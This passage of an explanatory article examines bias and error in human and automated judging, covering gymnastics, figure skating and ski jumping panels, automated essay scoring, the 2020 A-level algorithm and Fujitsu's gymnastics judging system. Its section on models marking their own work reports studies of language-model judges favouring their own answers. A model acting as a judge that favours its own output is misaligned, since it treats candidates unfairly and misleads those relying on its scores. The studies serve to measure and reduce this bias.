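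That test was somewhat unfair to the reference judges. A typical panel in artistic gymnastics had five ordinary judges and two reference judges. If all five ordinary judges missed a step and both reference judges saw it, the median would match the five, and the reference judges would look wrong. But the recommendation is still sensible, because one person's mistake moves an average of two scores much more than an average of seven.

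The same problem affects another of their findings, that female judges' marks in artistic gymnastics were about 15% more accurate than men's. Women there almost always judge women's events, which have shorter routines and fewer types of apparatus to learn. The gap was smaller in trampoline, where men and women sit on the same panels. *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025), a review of 68 works, suggests that women may instead be more reluctant to depart from the consensus. That would make their marks look more accurate when the consensus is the reference.

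*Judging the Judges: A General Framework* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018) reports a similar pattern of error in other sports, including diving, figure skating and ski jumping. Dressage had a more basic problem, because its judges disagreed about what a good performance is. Averaging their scores gives a compromise between standards rather than a more accurate measurement.

### Testing for favouritism

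A test for favouritism first has to correct for each judge's general severity. A judge who gives everyone high marks, compatriots included, could look partisan without being so. Half of the 34 studies of compatriot bias in Braeunig's review did not make this correction.

Heiniger and Mercier subtracted each judge's general severity, then estimated how much higher judges scored gymnasts from their own country. The table gives this bonus as a multiple of the typical judging error.

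| Discipline | All gymnasts | Top eight in finals |
|---|---|---|
| Men's artistic | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Women's artistic | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Rhythmic | 0.34 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Aerobic | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Acrobatic | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Trampoline | −0.05 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) |

For the best men in artistic finals, the bonus is 0.06 to 0.15 points. A few judges had biases two to three times as large as the typical error from all causes. The researchers found no significant tendency to mark down a compatriot's closest rivals, although Braeunig notes that in their 2021 journal version they found a very small one in women's artistic and rhythmic gymnastics.

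The bias had a limited effect on results, partly because the federation keeps gymnasts' compatriots off the judging panels for apparatus finals. Only 4 of 740 performances in those finals were marked by a compatriot. All-around finals need too many judges to exclude compatriots, who marked 330 of 1,990 performances. Removing their marks changed the ranking in 42% of the all-around finals but altered only one podium. The 42% probably overstates the effect of bias, since removing an unbiased mark can also reorder gymnasts with nearly equal scores.

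Diving gives a similar result. *Assessing Judging Bias* (Emerson, Seltzer and Lin, 2009) examined the judges at the 2000 Olympics. According to Braeunig, its regression allowed for each judge's leniency and still found significant favouritism toward compatriots. Emerson and Meredith (2011) reached the same conclusion about those Games with a permutation test. This test repeatedly shuffles which scores are labelled as given to compatriots, and each time recalculates the gap between those scores and the rest. If the real gap is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation.

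Across the better studies in Braeunig's review, judges favoured compatriots by 13% to 50% of the usual spread between judges' scores for the same performance. The bias can be larger for individual countries. In ski jumping, Science Norway reports a bonus of 0.22 points for one country, where judges' scores for the same jump typically vary by 0.3.

An organiser without reference scores can more simply count how often each judge gives the highest mark, which should be about 20% of the time on a panel of five. Krumer and colleagues found that, before freeski halfpipe began trimming scores, judges gave compatriots the highest mark significantly more often than that. A generous judge will exceed 20% for everybody, so it is best to compare each judge's rate for compatriots with their rate for other athletes.

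All of these tests compare one judge with the rest of the panel. They assume that a compatriot's presence doesn't affect the other judges, and in figure skating it apparently did.

### When fellow judges join in

The economist Eric Zitzewitz measured the full advantage of having a compatriot on the panel by comparing the scores that the same skaters received with and without one. *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2012) summarises the results of this earlier work, which covered the 2000–01 and 2001–02 seasons. The compatriot judge gave a higher score, but so did the other judges, who together contributed 70% to 75% of the skater's total advantage.

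A test within the panel can easily miss this. Suppose a compatriot adds 0.3 and each of the eight other judges adds 0.1. The panel's mean rises by 1.1/9, or 0.12. An analyst who compares the compatriot with the other judges sees a difference of only 0.2. If the analyst assumes the others were unbiased, they will estimate the effect on the mean as 0.2/9, or 0.02, which is less than a fifth of the real effect.

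Zitzewitz interprets the pattern as vote trading, in which judges support each other's skaters. The data fitted two voting blocs, with France, Poland, Russia and Ukraine in one and Canada, Germany, Italy and the United States in the other. Shared taste might explain some of this, but not why a judge would score a foreign skater higher when a judge from the skater's country is also on the panel.

In ski jumping, judges also favoured athletes from their own country, but the other four judges on the panel seemed to score those athletes slightly lower, which left them no better or worse off (Zitzewitz, 2014, *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*). Zitzewitz thinks incentives are part of the reason. Ski jumping's international federation picked the least biased judges, while skating's national federations picked the most biased of their own.

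Later research has made the contrast less clear. Braeunig cites a 2022 study that found that ski jumping judges reinforced each other's favouritism, but only when there were no spectators, and another from the same year that found that indirect effects in ski jumping become much weaker after allowing for home advantage. In dressage, judges also seem to favour riders who have a compatriot on the panel, perhaps because no judge wants to give the outlying score. That reluctance would produce the same shared error as a corrupt deal between judges.

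Braeunig also doubts that vote trading adds much in skating, because the total compatriot effect there was only 14% to 18% of the spread between judges, near the low end of the estimates for simple favouritism. I think this comparison is misleading, because Zitzewitz's 14% to 18% is a rise in the panel's average score, while the other estimates describe one judge's bonus. If one judge out of nine adds 45% of the spread, the average rises by only 5% of the spread. An effect of 14% or more therefore suggests that other judges helped, for whatever reason.

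### The 2002 scandal and the reforms

At the 2002 Winter Olympics, five of the nine judges in the pairs event placed a Russian pair ahead of a Canadian pair who most observers thought had skated better. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, said her national federation had pressured her to vote for the Russians in exchange for a vote for a French couple in ice dancing, but she later withdrew the statement. The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions* recounts that the International Olympic Committee gave the Canadians a duplicate gold medal, and that the International Skating Union voted to change the judging system four months after the scandal.

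The old system ranked skaters by their median placing, which protected the result against a partisan minority but not against five of the nine judges agreeing in advance. A skater with five first places won even if the other four judges ranked them last.

From the 2002–03 season, the union stopped revealing which judge gave which score and began leaving out some scores at random. It hoped that anonymity would let judges break a corrupt bargain without being caught. Panels at major championships also went from nine judges to fourteen, and later to twelve. Over the following two seasons, a new points system gave each jump, spin or other element a fixed base value, which judges adjusted for how well the skater performed it. A trimmed mean replaced the median placing.

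Zitzewitz compared 16 events from before the scandal with 23 that had anonymous judges but the old marks, and 107 that had both anonymity and the new system. After anonymity began, the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel was about 20% larger. The increase was not statistically significant, so it doesn't prove that anonymity increased the advantage, but the larger panels alone should have reduced it. The share of skaters with a compatriot on the panel also rose, from 53% to 69%.

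Under the new system, the compatriot effect appeared in the judges' marks for execution and overall quality, but not in the base values or the deductions for obvious faults such as falls. The advantage in the total score was slightly larger than before the scandal. Skaters also scored 0.09 points higher when a compatriot was judging another discipline at the same event, compared with 0.39 for a compatriot on their own panel. The 0.09-point bonus is hard to explain except by vote trading.

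Leaving out scores at random also added noise. Zitzewitz cites the 2006 world championship in pairs skating, where the silver and bronze medallists would have changed places if every judge's score had been eligible to count. He recommends publishing each judge's scores under the judge's name, in a form that outsiders can easily analyse. According to Braeunig, disclosure seems to have reduced favouritism in ski jumping, but a 2024 study of figure skating, which did not allow for how lenient each judge was, found no such benefit.

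### Judges who see each other's scores

Judges can come to share errors even when no loyalty or deal is involved. Mercier and Heiniger cite a 2008 experiment by Boen and colleagues in which gymnastics judges saw the rest of the panel's marks and adapted their own to match. Boen and colleagues attributed this to informational influence, meaning that the judges treated the other marks as evidence about the routine.

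What this does to accuracy depends on whom the judges follow. Take the five scores for the tumbling routine, 8.1, 8.4, 8.3, 8.7 and 8.5. If every judge moves halfway toward the mean of 8.4, the range shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3, but the mean stays the same. The panel looks twice as consistent and is no more accurate. If the other four move halfway toward the judge who gave 8.7, the range shrinks by the same amount but the mean rises to 8.55, and the panel's error grows from 0.20 to 0.35. (Seeing a machine's score first could pull the judges together in the same way.)

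In both cases the organiser also loses the warning that a wide spread of scores gives. Gymnastics now puts screens between the judges' tables. Mercier told Olympics.com that the system needs seven separate views, each based on what the judge saw live, before any discussion.

Monitoring can also encourage conformity if judges know that officials will compare their scores with the consensus, but Krumer and colleagues found that the spread of freeski scores did not fall after the sport introduced its automatic alert.

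### Two markers for one essay

Exam boards can check their markers more easily than a federation can check its judges, because a script doesn't change. Senior examiners agree on a mark for some scripts, and the board mixes those scripts into a marker's ordinary work. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, used such checks in its 2018 update of *Marking Consistency Metrics* to estimate how often candidates receive the grade that senior examiners' marks would have given them. The figure was 96% for a mathematics qualification and 52% for one in English language and literature. Two ordinary markers would usually agree with each other even less often, since they can make different errors.

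Marking every script twice and averaging the marks would reduce the markers' error by 29% if their errors were independent, and by 23% if the correlation between their errors were 0.2. By a rough calculation, double marking would raise the share of correct grades in the English qualification from 52% to about 64% with independent errors, or 61% with a correlation of 0.2. This assumes that candidates are spread evenly within each grade and that marking errors follow a normal distribution. The improvement is real, but it requires twice as much marking and would still leave more than a third of the grades wrong.

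Most of the gain disappears if the second marker can see the first mark. If seeing it raises the correlation between their errors to 0.8, the error falls by only 5%. The same arithmetic applies when the second marker is a machine, whose errors may or may not resemble the first marker's.

### Which errors cancel

Individual severity and lapses of attention cancel well, as long as different judges have different habits and miss different things. Opposing loyalties cancel only between competitors who each have a supporter on the panel. Suppose two of nine judges each add 0.3 for a compatriot. The two favoured gymnasts each gain 0.03, which leaves the gap between them unchanged, but a gymnast with no compatriot on the panel falls 0.03 behind both. Balancing the panel by nationality also fails if one judge is more partisan than the other.

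Reputation and running order usually affect the whole panel, and averaging can't remove these effects when every judge knows the athletes' reputations and watches them in the same order. Mercier and Heiniger cite research in which skating judges overrated athletes with a good reputation, and gymnasts received better marks when they performed last instead of first, or when they followed someone who had done well.

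An organiser can sometimes make a shared error vary from judge to judge. If several people mark the same essays or recordings, each can take them in a different order, and much of the effect of running order will cancel. Judges who sit in different parts of the hall won't all have the same bad view of a landing. Hiding names removes the effect of reputation on an essay's mark, but judges at an Olympic final can see who is competing.

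Shared taste and bloc voting are harder to break up, and choosing judges from different countries may not be enough. Braeunig cites Seltzer and Glass, who found that East and West German skating judges scored alike during the Cold War, although they belonged to opposing blocs. Five judges from five countries who all attended the same training course may differ less than five from one country who learned the sport in different ways.

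Variety among judges helps a panel when it lowers the correlation between their errors, and this can matter more than individual accuracy. In the running example, adding a sixth judge like the other five, with an error of 0.30, would reduce the panel's error from 0.180 to 0.173. Adding a less accurate judge, with an error of 0.40 but whose errors are independent of the others', would reduce it to 0.164. Only reference scores would reveal this benefit, because this judge would look like the worst on the panel when measured against the panel's average.

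## Finding the systematic errors of an automated judge

A single automated judge has no other judges to be compared with, so finding its bias requires specially designed tests. Essay marking is the best place to study these tests because testing companies have run scoring software alongside human markers for many years.

### How a scoring model learns from human marks

Older scoring programs measure features of a text, such as sentence length, vocabulary and the number of grammatical errors. The developer uses essays that people have marked to choose the weights that bring the weighted sum of these features closest to the human marks. E-rater, the scoring engine of the American testing company ETS, combines its features in this way.

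A language model works from the text itself. Some organisers give it the marking scale and ask for a score. Others first fine-tune it, adjusting the model on marked examples. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used a version of Google's Gemma 3 fine-tuned on 480 essays from TOEFL, ETS's English test for non-native speakers. Each example contained the marking scale, the question, the essay and the human mark as a number, with no explanation.

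Training a model on human marks also rewards it for reproducing the markers' shared errors. If all the markers marked one dialect too harshly, an equally harsh model would look more accurate than a fairer one, even in validation on new essays marked by the same kind of people.

### High agreement with a bias inside it

The usual measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa. It is 1 when the model and the human markers always agree, and 0 when they agree no more than they would if someone shuffled the model's marks at random among the essays.

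Gayed's results show how it works. The public data give only three levels for each essay: low, medium and high. The model matched the human level on 9,413 of 12,100 essays, was one level off on 2,685 and two levels off on 2. Kappa squares each distance, so an error of one level counts as 1 and an error of two levels as 4, which makes 2,693 in total. With shuffled marks, the total would be about 9,048. Therefore

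kappa = 1 − 2,693/9,048 = 0.70

Kappa compares the mean squared difference between the two sets of marks with what it would be if the marks were shuffled at random. Because it pools all the essays, a bias against a small group barely affects it. Suppose that human and machine marks both have a standard deviation of 1 point and a mean squared difference of 0.40. Shuffling would raise that difference to 2, so kappa is 0.80. If the machine now starts to give one candidate in ten half a point less, this adds only 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 to the mean squared difference, and kappa falls to 0.79. Hardly anyone would notice the change, although those candidates could lose a university place over half a point.

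### Four tests

To find the average error by group and type of work, the organiser subtracts the reference score from the machine's score for each essay, then averages the differences for each combination of group and type. The figures below are invented, with 200 essays in each of the four combinations.

| | Opinion essays | Stories | Both types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
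| Group B | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Both groups | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The overall average error is zero. The group averages differ by a modest 0.2, but this gap comes entirely from group B's stories, which score 0.4 too low compared with everything else. If individual errors within each combination have a standard deviation of 0.6, the average of 200 has a standard error of about 0.04, so chance could not plausibly produce the average error of −0.3 for those stories. With ten essays in each combination, the standard error would be 0.19 and the result would be inconclusive.

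Groups also differ in how well they write, which can distort the results of this test. Many models bunch their scores toward the middle of the scale and so mark strong essays down. A group with many strong essays will then seem to face a bias, even if the model scores its essays the same way as everyone else's. It is therefore better to compare essays from different groups with similar reference scores.

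To test whether an irrelevant feature affects the machine's scores, the organiser changes only that feature, such as the candidate's name or the use of British or American spelling, and has the machine score both versions. The average difference over a few hundred pairs is the effect of that feature. The test needs no reference scores, because both versions deserve the same mark, so it can reveal a bias that the human markers share.

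In one of Gayed's essays, a computer error had replaced every apostrophe with another symbol, which a marker could easily mistake for bad spelling. An organiser could test for that directly by changing only the apostrophes. But someone has to think of the feature first, and some features can't be changed without changing others. For example, reorganising an essay's argument the way writers from another country would organise it also changes how good the argument is.

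Systematic errors can be found by giving the judge items whose correct score is known, such as a blank page, a copy of the question, or an essay into which an examiner has inserted ten grammatical errors. That essay should lose marks for grammar but not for ideas. Essays written to fool a scorer are a special case of such items. These tests also reveal a judge that is only guessing, which could otherwise seem unbiased because it favours nobody.

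The scores treated as known also need checking. Gayed's model differed from the human raters by two levels on only two essays, which it marked high and they marked low. Both essays read like competent work but break off mid-sentence, so the raters may have had good reasons for the low marks that the surviving text does not show.

Running the same essays through a language model several times shows its occasion noise, which is the variation in its scores from run to run. Averaging the runs reduces that noise but leaves the bias. Suppose a model marks one kind of essay 0.3 too low on average, and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4. A single run has a root-mean-square error of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.50. Averaging 16 runs reduces the error to 0.32, but more runs cannot reduce it below 0.30.

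Gayed reports that Mizumoto and Eguchi (2023) had GPT-3 mark the same 12,100 TOEFL essays. The model's scores agreed much better across its own repeated runs (kappa 0.68) than with the human levels (kappa 0.39). Many users set the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero. This makes the scores repeatable but no more correct. All four tests also need repeating after the model is updated. Gayed cites Pack and colleagues (2024), who found that the correlation between language models' marks and human marks fell between two dates.

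### E-rater and the essays from mainland China

*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014), an ETS study, compared e-rater with human raters on the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. Average scores were almost identical for most groups, but e-rater scored essays from mainland China much higher than people did. There was no such gap for other Asian countries or for Taiwan, which shares a language with mainland China, so first language alone cannot explain the gap. The way candidates learn or prepare to write essays may be part of the reason.

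Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, examined essays from an earlier version of the GRE to find out why the scores differed. Human raters seemed to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. For instance, a person might give an essay that ignores the question no more than 3, however good its English. In a weighted sum, rich vocabulary can make up for any other weakness. According to Barkaoui and Woodworth's summary of the results, e-rater was less severe on language errors than people were, overvalued organisation and development, and occasionally undervalued content.

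*Smart Students, Dumb Algorithms*, a news article about this research, puts the gaps at 1.3 points in favour of students from mainland China and 0.81 points against African American students, on a scale of 0 to 6. Gaps this large could have changed many candidates' prospects, but Ramineni and Williamson report that ETS's procedure kept them from harming final scores. ETS used e-rater only to check the human score, and had another person score the essay when the two differed by more than a set amount.

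*A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Attali, Williamson and colleagues, 2014) tested this procedure by deliberately biasing e-rater to simulate training it on weaker candidates. The number of essays needing another opinion rose by between 5% and 8%, yet the agreement of the final writing scores also rose, probably because of the extra human marks. Someone who looked only at agreement would have preferred the biased version.

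E-rater's accuracy can also depend on who takes the test. Zhang, Breyer and Lorenz (2013) found in *Investigating the Suitability of Implementing e-rater* that e-rater's results were not stable across the candidates for another English test, possibly because candidates within each country were so similar.

### Language models as essay markers

Gayed's test essays came from speakers of 11 first languages, with 1,100 essays for each, and answered eight questions that were not in the model's training data. Kappa varied little between questions, from 0.68 to 0.73. But at each of the three levels assigned by human raters, the model gave higher scores to writers with a European first language than to those whose first language was Chinese, Japanese or Korean. On the five-point scale, the gap was 0.21 points at the low level, 0.33 at the medium and 0.30 at the high. Among essays that people had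 rated high, the model's rating matched for 86% of those by German speakers but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers.

The model scored Korean speakers lower than average for their level and Spanish speakers higher. An uneven mix of training essays does not explain this difference, because the training set had 56 essays by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers.

Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in quality. Each level covers a range of marks, and European writers at the medium level may have been nearer the top of that range. Gayed says the public data cannot show whether they were, but the share of each group at each level allows a rough estimate of the difference. If the human marks in each group follow a normal distribution, European writers at the medium level would have averaged only about 0.1 points more than East Asian writers. Noise in the human marks could explain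 some more of the 0.33 gap, but probably not all of it.

Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), whose work Gayed describes, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and tested it on 880 essays from the same collection, by speakers of four languages. Their model also favoured German speakers most, by 0.29 standard deviations. The two models therefore shared at least part of a bias, although different companies had built them. E-rater, by contrast, overrated writers from mainland China, while Gayed's model scored Chinese speakers lower than average for their level. An organiser therefore can't infer a new engine's biases from those of the old one.

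*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open-weight models that had no special training in marking. The models scored almost 40,000 essays from three collections, one by American school pupils and two by people learning English. The table gives some results for the best model, Llama 3.1 70B. The spread is the standard deviation of the marks.

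| What the model marked | Kappa | Average error | Human spread | Model spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays, overall quality, with a full marking guide | 0.60 | −0.05 | 1.01 | 0.91 |
| The same essays, with only the scale | 0.53 | −0.39 | 1.01 | 0.72 |
| Learners' essays (ELLIPSE), cohesion | 0.57 | −0.12 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Learners' essays (ELLIPSE), grammar | 0.20 | −1.04 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
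| Learners' essays (DREsS), content | 0.39 | +0.18 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

The model scored grammar more than a point too low on a scale from 1 to 5, but was nearly unbiased on cohesion in the same essays. Larger models were not always more accurate. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama was harsher than the 70-billion one on all three collections, and GPT-OSS 120B scored the ELLIPSE essays 1.57 points too low. The study tested older models and no commercial ones, so current systems may have quite different biases.

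A full marking guide in the prompt almost removed the bias on the school essays, but it increased the average error on cohesion from −0.12 to −0.55. Changing the prompt therefore calls for new bias tests.

In every row of the table, the model's marks vary less than the human marks. Gayed found the same kind of compression, with the model raising 42% of low essays to the medium level and lowering 27% of high ones. The two errors partly cancel in the average, so a model can have almost no overall bias while regularly marking the best writers too low. Even an accurate model would show some compression, though. Some essays are at the bottom of the human scale because their markers happened to be harsh, and an accurate model would score those higher.

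Kucia and colleagues also estimated how many human-marked essays it takes to detect a bias. They began with five essays and added five at a time until a 95% confidence interval for the average error no longer included zero. Five were usually enough for the ELLIPSE essays. The median for the school essays was 10, but the weakest bias took 1,460 essays to detect.

The low figures are optimistic because stopping at the first significant result will produce too many false alarms. Detecting a bias also takes fewer essays than measuring it well enough to correct it. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, estimating the average error to within 0.1 points takes about 250 essays for each group.

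A vendor's validation may not cover subgroups. LanguageCert, a company that runs language tests, states that one validation study of its writing scorer deals with large-scale score behaviour, not subgroup effects. A 2025 study of early-grade writing by Huang, Palermo and colleagues, summarised on the scoring company Measurement Inc.'s *Research & Expertise* page, compared subgroups using GPT-4o and a feature-based engine, and found some differences between subgroups in every model.

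### One marker or an average

Studies that favour automated judges often report that a model's scores agree with people's scores about as well as people's scores agree with each other. This compares the model with a single person, and even then it can make the model look better than it is.

Suppose that the true quality of essays has a variance of 1, and that each marker's errors are independent with a variance of 0.25. Two markers then have a kappa of 0.80 with each other. A machine as accurate as one marker, with errors independent of theirs, has a kappa of 0.84 with the average of the two, because the average contains less noise. The machine therefore looks better than a human marker even though it is equally accurate. The fair comparison for a panel of two is another panel of two, and the two panels' averages would have a kappa of 0.89.

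None of these studies shows a machine beating a panel:

- Gayed compared the model with the average of at least two raters, but did not report how well one rater, or a second pair, would match that average.
- Kucia and colleagues used one consensus score per essay and did not measure how much the human markers varied.
- The study on Measurement Inc.'s page found that a fine-tuned model came closest to human–human agreement, a one-person standard.

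For an exam board that gives each script to one marker, one person is the right comparison.

### Models that mark their own work

A language model that marks text may have to score its own writing, for instance when a student has used the same model. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than equally good work by others. It is hard to measure because a strong model may rate its own answers higher simply because they are better.

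Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate the two. Twenty models each answered 100 questions. Two others, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of ten, and the researchers treated two answers to the same question as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 then chose between its own answer and an equally good one. It made every choice twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own both times.

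They subtracted from this share a baseline, which was how often the model chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own. The baseline would be about half for a model that had no favourites and ignored the order.

| Model | Chose its own answer both times | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
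| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. Models that wrote better answers were not reliably fairer.

A model with a bias figure near zero can still be a poor judge. Llama 3.2 3B almost never chose the designated answer in both orders, which suggests that it was responding to position. On 100 pairs where one answer was clearly better, it picked the better one only 51 times. Yang and colleagues required at least 80 correct choices, and only three models met that threshold and had a small bias.

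The main weakness is how quality was measured. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by more than 0.25, the limit for treating two answers as equal, about half the time. Three experts grouped some of the hardest cases by quality, and their verdicts matched the automated ones for about 80% of the pairs. If the two scoring models undervalued LongCat's answers, some of LongCat's apparent self-preference would be sound judgement. Claude's negative figure could likewise be partly due to the scoring models overvaluing its answers.

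Yang and colleagues reduced the bias in four of the most affected models by 31.5% on average. They asked each model to judge separately which answer was better on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first did not reliably help.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a more uniform pattern in medical answers, where every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The two studies used different tasks and standards of quality, so they don't necessarily conflict. The preference can also extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found signs that models based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured one another, so using a different model from the same family may not remove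 the bias.

### The A-level algorithm of 2020

England's A-level results in 2020 show how a systematic error can pass the usual checks. A levels are the exams most university applicants take at 18. When the government cancelled them because of the pandemic, the education secretary told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years', according to the Economics Observatory. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have got and ranked their students in each subject.

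Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the algorithm. For a large class, it worked as follows:

1. It took the distribution of grades that the school's students had achieved in that subject in recent years.
2. It adjusted the distribution if this year's students had done better or worse in their exams at 16 than earlier students had.
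3. It gave out the resulting quota of grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

The teachers' proposed grades played no part in this, and the algorithm never processed any student's work. In Ofqual's worked example, 6 of a school's 89 students (6.7%) had got the top grade, A*, over three years. With a similar intake, a class of 30 at that school would get two A*s, even if three students deserved one. Improving schools got no credit for their progress either. Ofqual told schools that their trends were too unstable to predict from.

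Ofqual treated small classes differently because no statistical model can reliably predict the results of a handful of students. It calculated a class size, n, from that year's entry and earlier ones. If n was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. If n was above 15, grades came from the algorithm alone. Between those sizes, the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − n)/10, so they counted for 70% of the grade distribution in a class of 8.

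Teachers were generally optimistic. They proposed an A* for 13.9% of entries, compared with 7.7% of results in 2019. Much of this generosity remained in the final grades of small classes, but not in those of large ones. In Latin, where 72% of schools had a class below the lower limit, the share of A* grades was 19.2 percentage points above the statistical prediction. In mathematics, where only 9% of schools did, it was 0.2 points above. Ofqual had considered lowering the grades of large classes to compensate, but decided that this would disadvantage their students even more.

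The process lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers had proposed, or about 281,000, and raised 2.2%. Most of the lowered grades fell by one grade, but 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more. Many of the teachers' grades were too high, so the 39.1% is not an error rate. The more serious fault was that the algorithm lowered grades partly on the basis of the school's past results and the size of the class.

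Ofqual had tested the method on 2019 results. In 51 of 55 subjects, it placed more than 90% of students within one grade of their actual result, but one grade can decide a university place. Ofqual also assumed in the test that the teachers' rankings were correct. It compared the method's accuracy with the consistency of ordinary exam marking, so the standard was normal marking rather than a panel.

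Ofqual had looked for bias against social groups and reported none. James Carr pointed out in Schools Week that grades had nevertheless fallen further for poorer pupils. In *Annex Q* (2020), Ofqual replied that the reductions were similar across groups, though larger for better-off students at A and A* and for poorer students at lower grades. The method was most likely to misjudge strong students at schools with weak past results, but none of these averages isolates them. There are so few of them in any group that their losses hardly affect its average.

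People noticed the error because schools could compare the results with a second score, the grades they had submitted. The number of reductions caused an outcry on results day. Ofqual had also published the technical details, and outside analysts began to work through them, but even they found the effects hard to follow. FFT Education Datalab first concluded in *A level results 2020* (2020) that one step worked against larger schools, then withdrew the claim a few days later.

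Within days, the authorities stopped relying on the algorithm alone. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) defines each final grade as the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. In *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020), the regulator described its search for students whom the model might have misjudged and concluded that an appeal process after the results had been essential. Taking the higher grade reversed the algorithm's reductions but also kept the teachers' optimistic grades, so at least 13.9% of the final grades were A*.

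## Automated judging in gymnastics, baseball and tennis

Gymnastics, baseball and tennis use automated judging in different ways. At most big tennis tournaments, cameras have replaced the line judges. Major League Baseball keeps its umpires but lets players appeal calls on a few pitches a game to a tracking system. In artistic gymnastics, software measures the routines but people still give every score, though the president of the international federation would like machines to take over.

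### Two scores for one routine

A gymnast's total score has two main parts. The difficulty score, or D score, adds up the values of the hardest elements in the routine, credit for required kinds of element, and bonuses for some combinations. Two judges write the routine down in shorthand and agree on one score. The execution score, or E score, starts at ten, and a larger panel deducts marks for faults such as bent knees or a step on landing. These judges work separately, and the final E score is a trimmed mean of their scores.

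Averaging reduces error in execution scores but not in difficulty scores. The two difficulty judges produce a single score between them, so a mistake changes the gymnast's total by the full difference in value between the element performed and the one credited. Suppose a double somersault is worth 0.6 with a straight body and 0.4 with bent hips. Misjudging the hips would change the total by 0.2.

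Difficulty also depends more on physical facts, such as how far a body turned or bent. Both reasons make it the better place to start with a machine, and the federation started there. When Fujitsu's Judging Support System (JSS) first appeared officially in 2019, the federation described it as an additional tool for confirming difficulty scores, according to *Fujitsu video analysis at Worlds* (2019).

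### From camera images to joint angles

The first version of JSS used laser sensors, but the system now uses cameras, according to *AI-assisted gymnastics judging is here* (Buntz, 2024). Before the 2019 world championships, organisers asked 527 gymnasts to consent to a laser scan of their bodies, NDTV reported. NVIDIA, which supplied the graphics processor, says the system then measured speeds, angles and skeletal positions in real time.

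The present version has four to eight cameras around each apparatus, according to Life.ru's *Международная федерация гимнастики хочет заменить судей на ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report. It works roughly as follows:

1. The cameras film the gymnast from several sides at once.
2. An AI model locates the joints and limbs in the images.
3. The system combines the views into a virtual skeleton and a three-dimensional model of the body, a step that *Gymnastics Judge’s Helper* also describes.
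4. It calculates the angles between parts of the body.
5. It uses the movement to recognise which element the gymnast performed.

The fourth step is simple geometry. Suppose the system places a gymnast's shoulder 50 cm directly above the hip, and the knee 39 cm below the hip and 10 cm in front of it. The thigh then leans forward by about 14°, so the angle at the hip is about 166° instead of the 180° of a straight body. If the system mistakenly placed the knee 2 cm further forward, it would report 163°, an error of about three degrees, which can matter when the rules set a limit.

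*Element Recognition Criteria*, from World Gymnastics (the international federation's new name), describes the system's angles and distances as "more accurate than the human eye". It adds that no judge can be expected to match the system's accuracy when an angle is close to the limit. This is very plausible for a judge who sees a somersault once, from one side, but the claim only compares the system with judges and does not give the size of its error. An organiser would need to know the error in degrees for each apparatus to set a fair limit, because the equipment and the gymnast's limbs block the cameras' view differently on each one.

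Angles describe some body shapes poorly. Rick McCharles, a career gymnastics coach who supports the Fujitsu project, complains that the 2026 software cannot analyse curved lines of the body (McCharles (2026), in *Worlds 2026 Rotterdam Fujitsu Judging Support System Webinar Summary*). He doesn't explain why, but a skeleton made of straight segments would have this weakness. If a gymnast's body curves smoothly, turning through 40° between the shoulders and the knees, the straight lines from shoulder to hip and from hip to knee meet at 160°. They meet at the same angle if a gymnast keeps a straight back and straight thighs but bends 20° at the hips. A judge can easily tell a gentle curve from a fold at the hips, and might consider only the fold a fault.

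### From four apparatus to ten

The federation introduced JSS a few apparatus at a time. World Gymnastics' *Judging Support System (JSS)* and Fujitsu's *Judging Support System Co-development with FIG* between them give this history:

| World championships | Apparatus with JSS | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart 2019 | Pommel horse, rings, men's vault, women's vault | Superior jury |
| Kitakyushu 2021 | The same, plus balance beam | Superior jury |
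| Liverpool 2022 | The same, plus horizontal bar and uneven bars | Superior jury |
| Antwerp 2023 | All ten | Superior jury |
| Jakarta 2025 | All ten | Superior jury; supervisors on two apparatus, as a trial |
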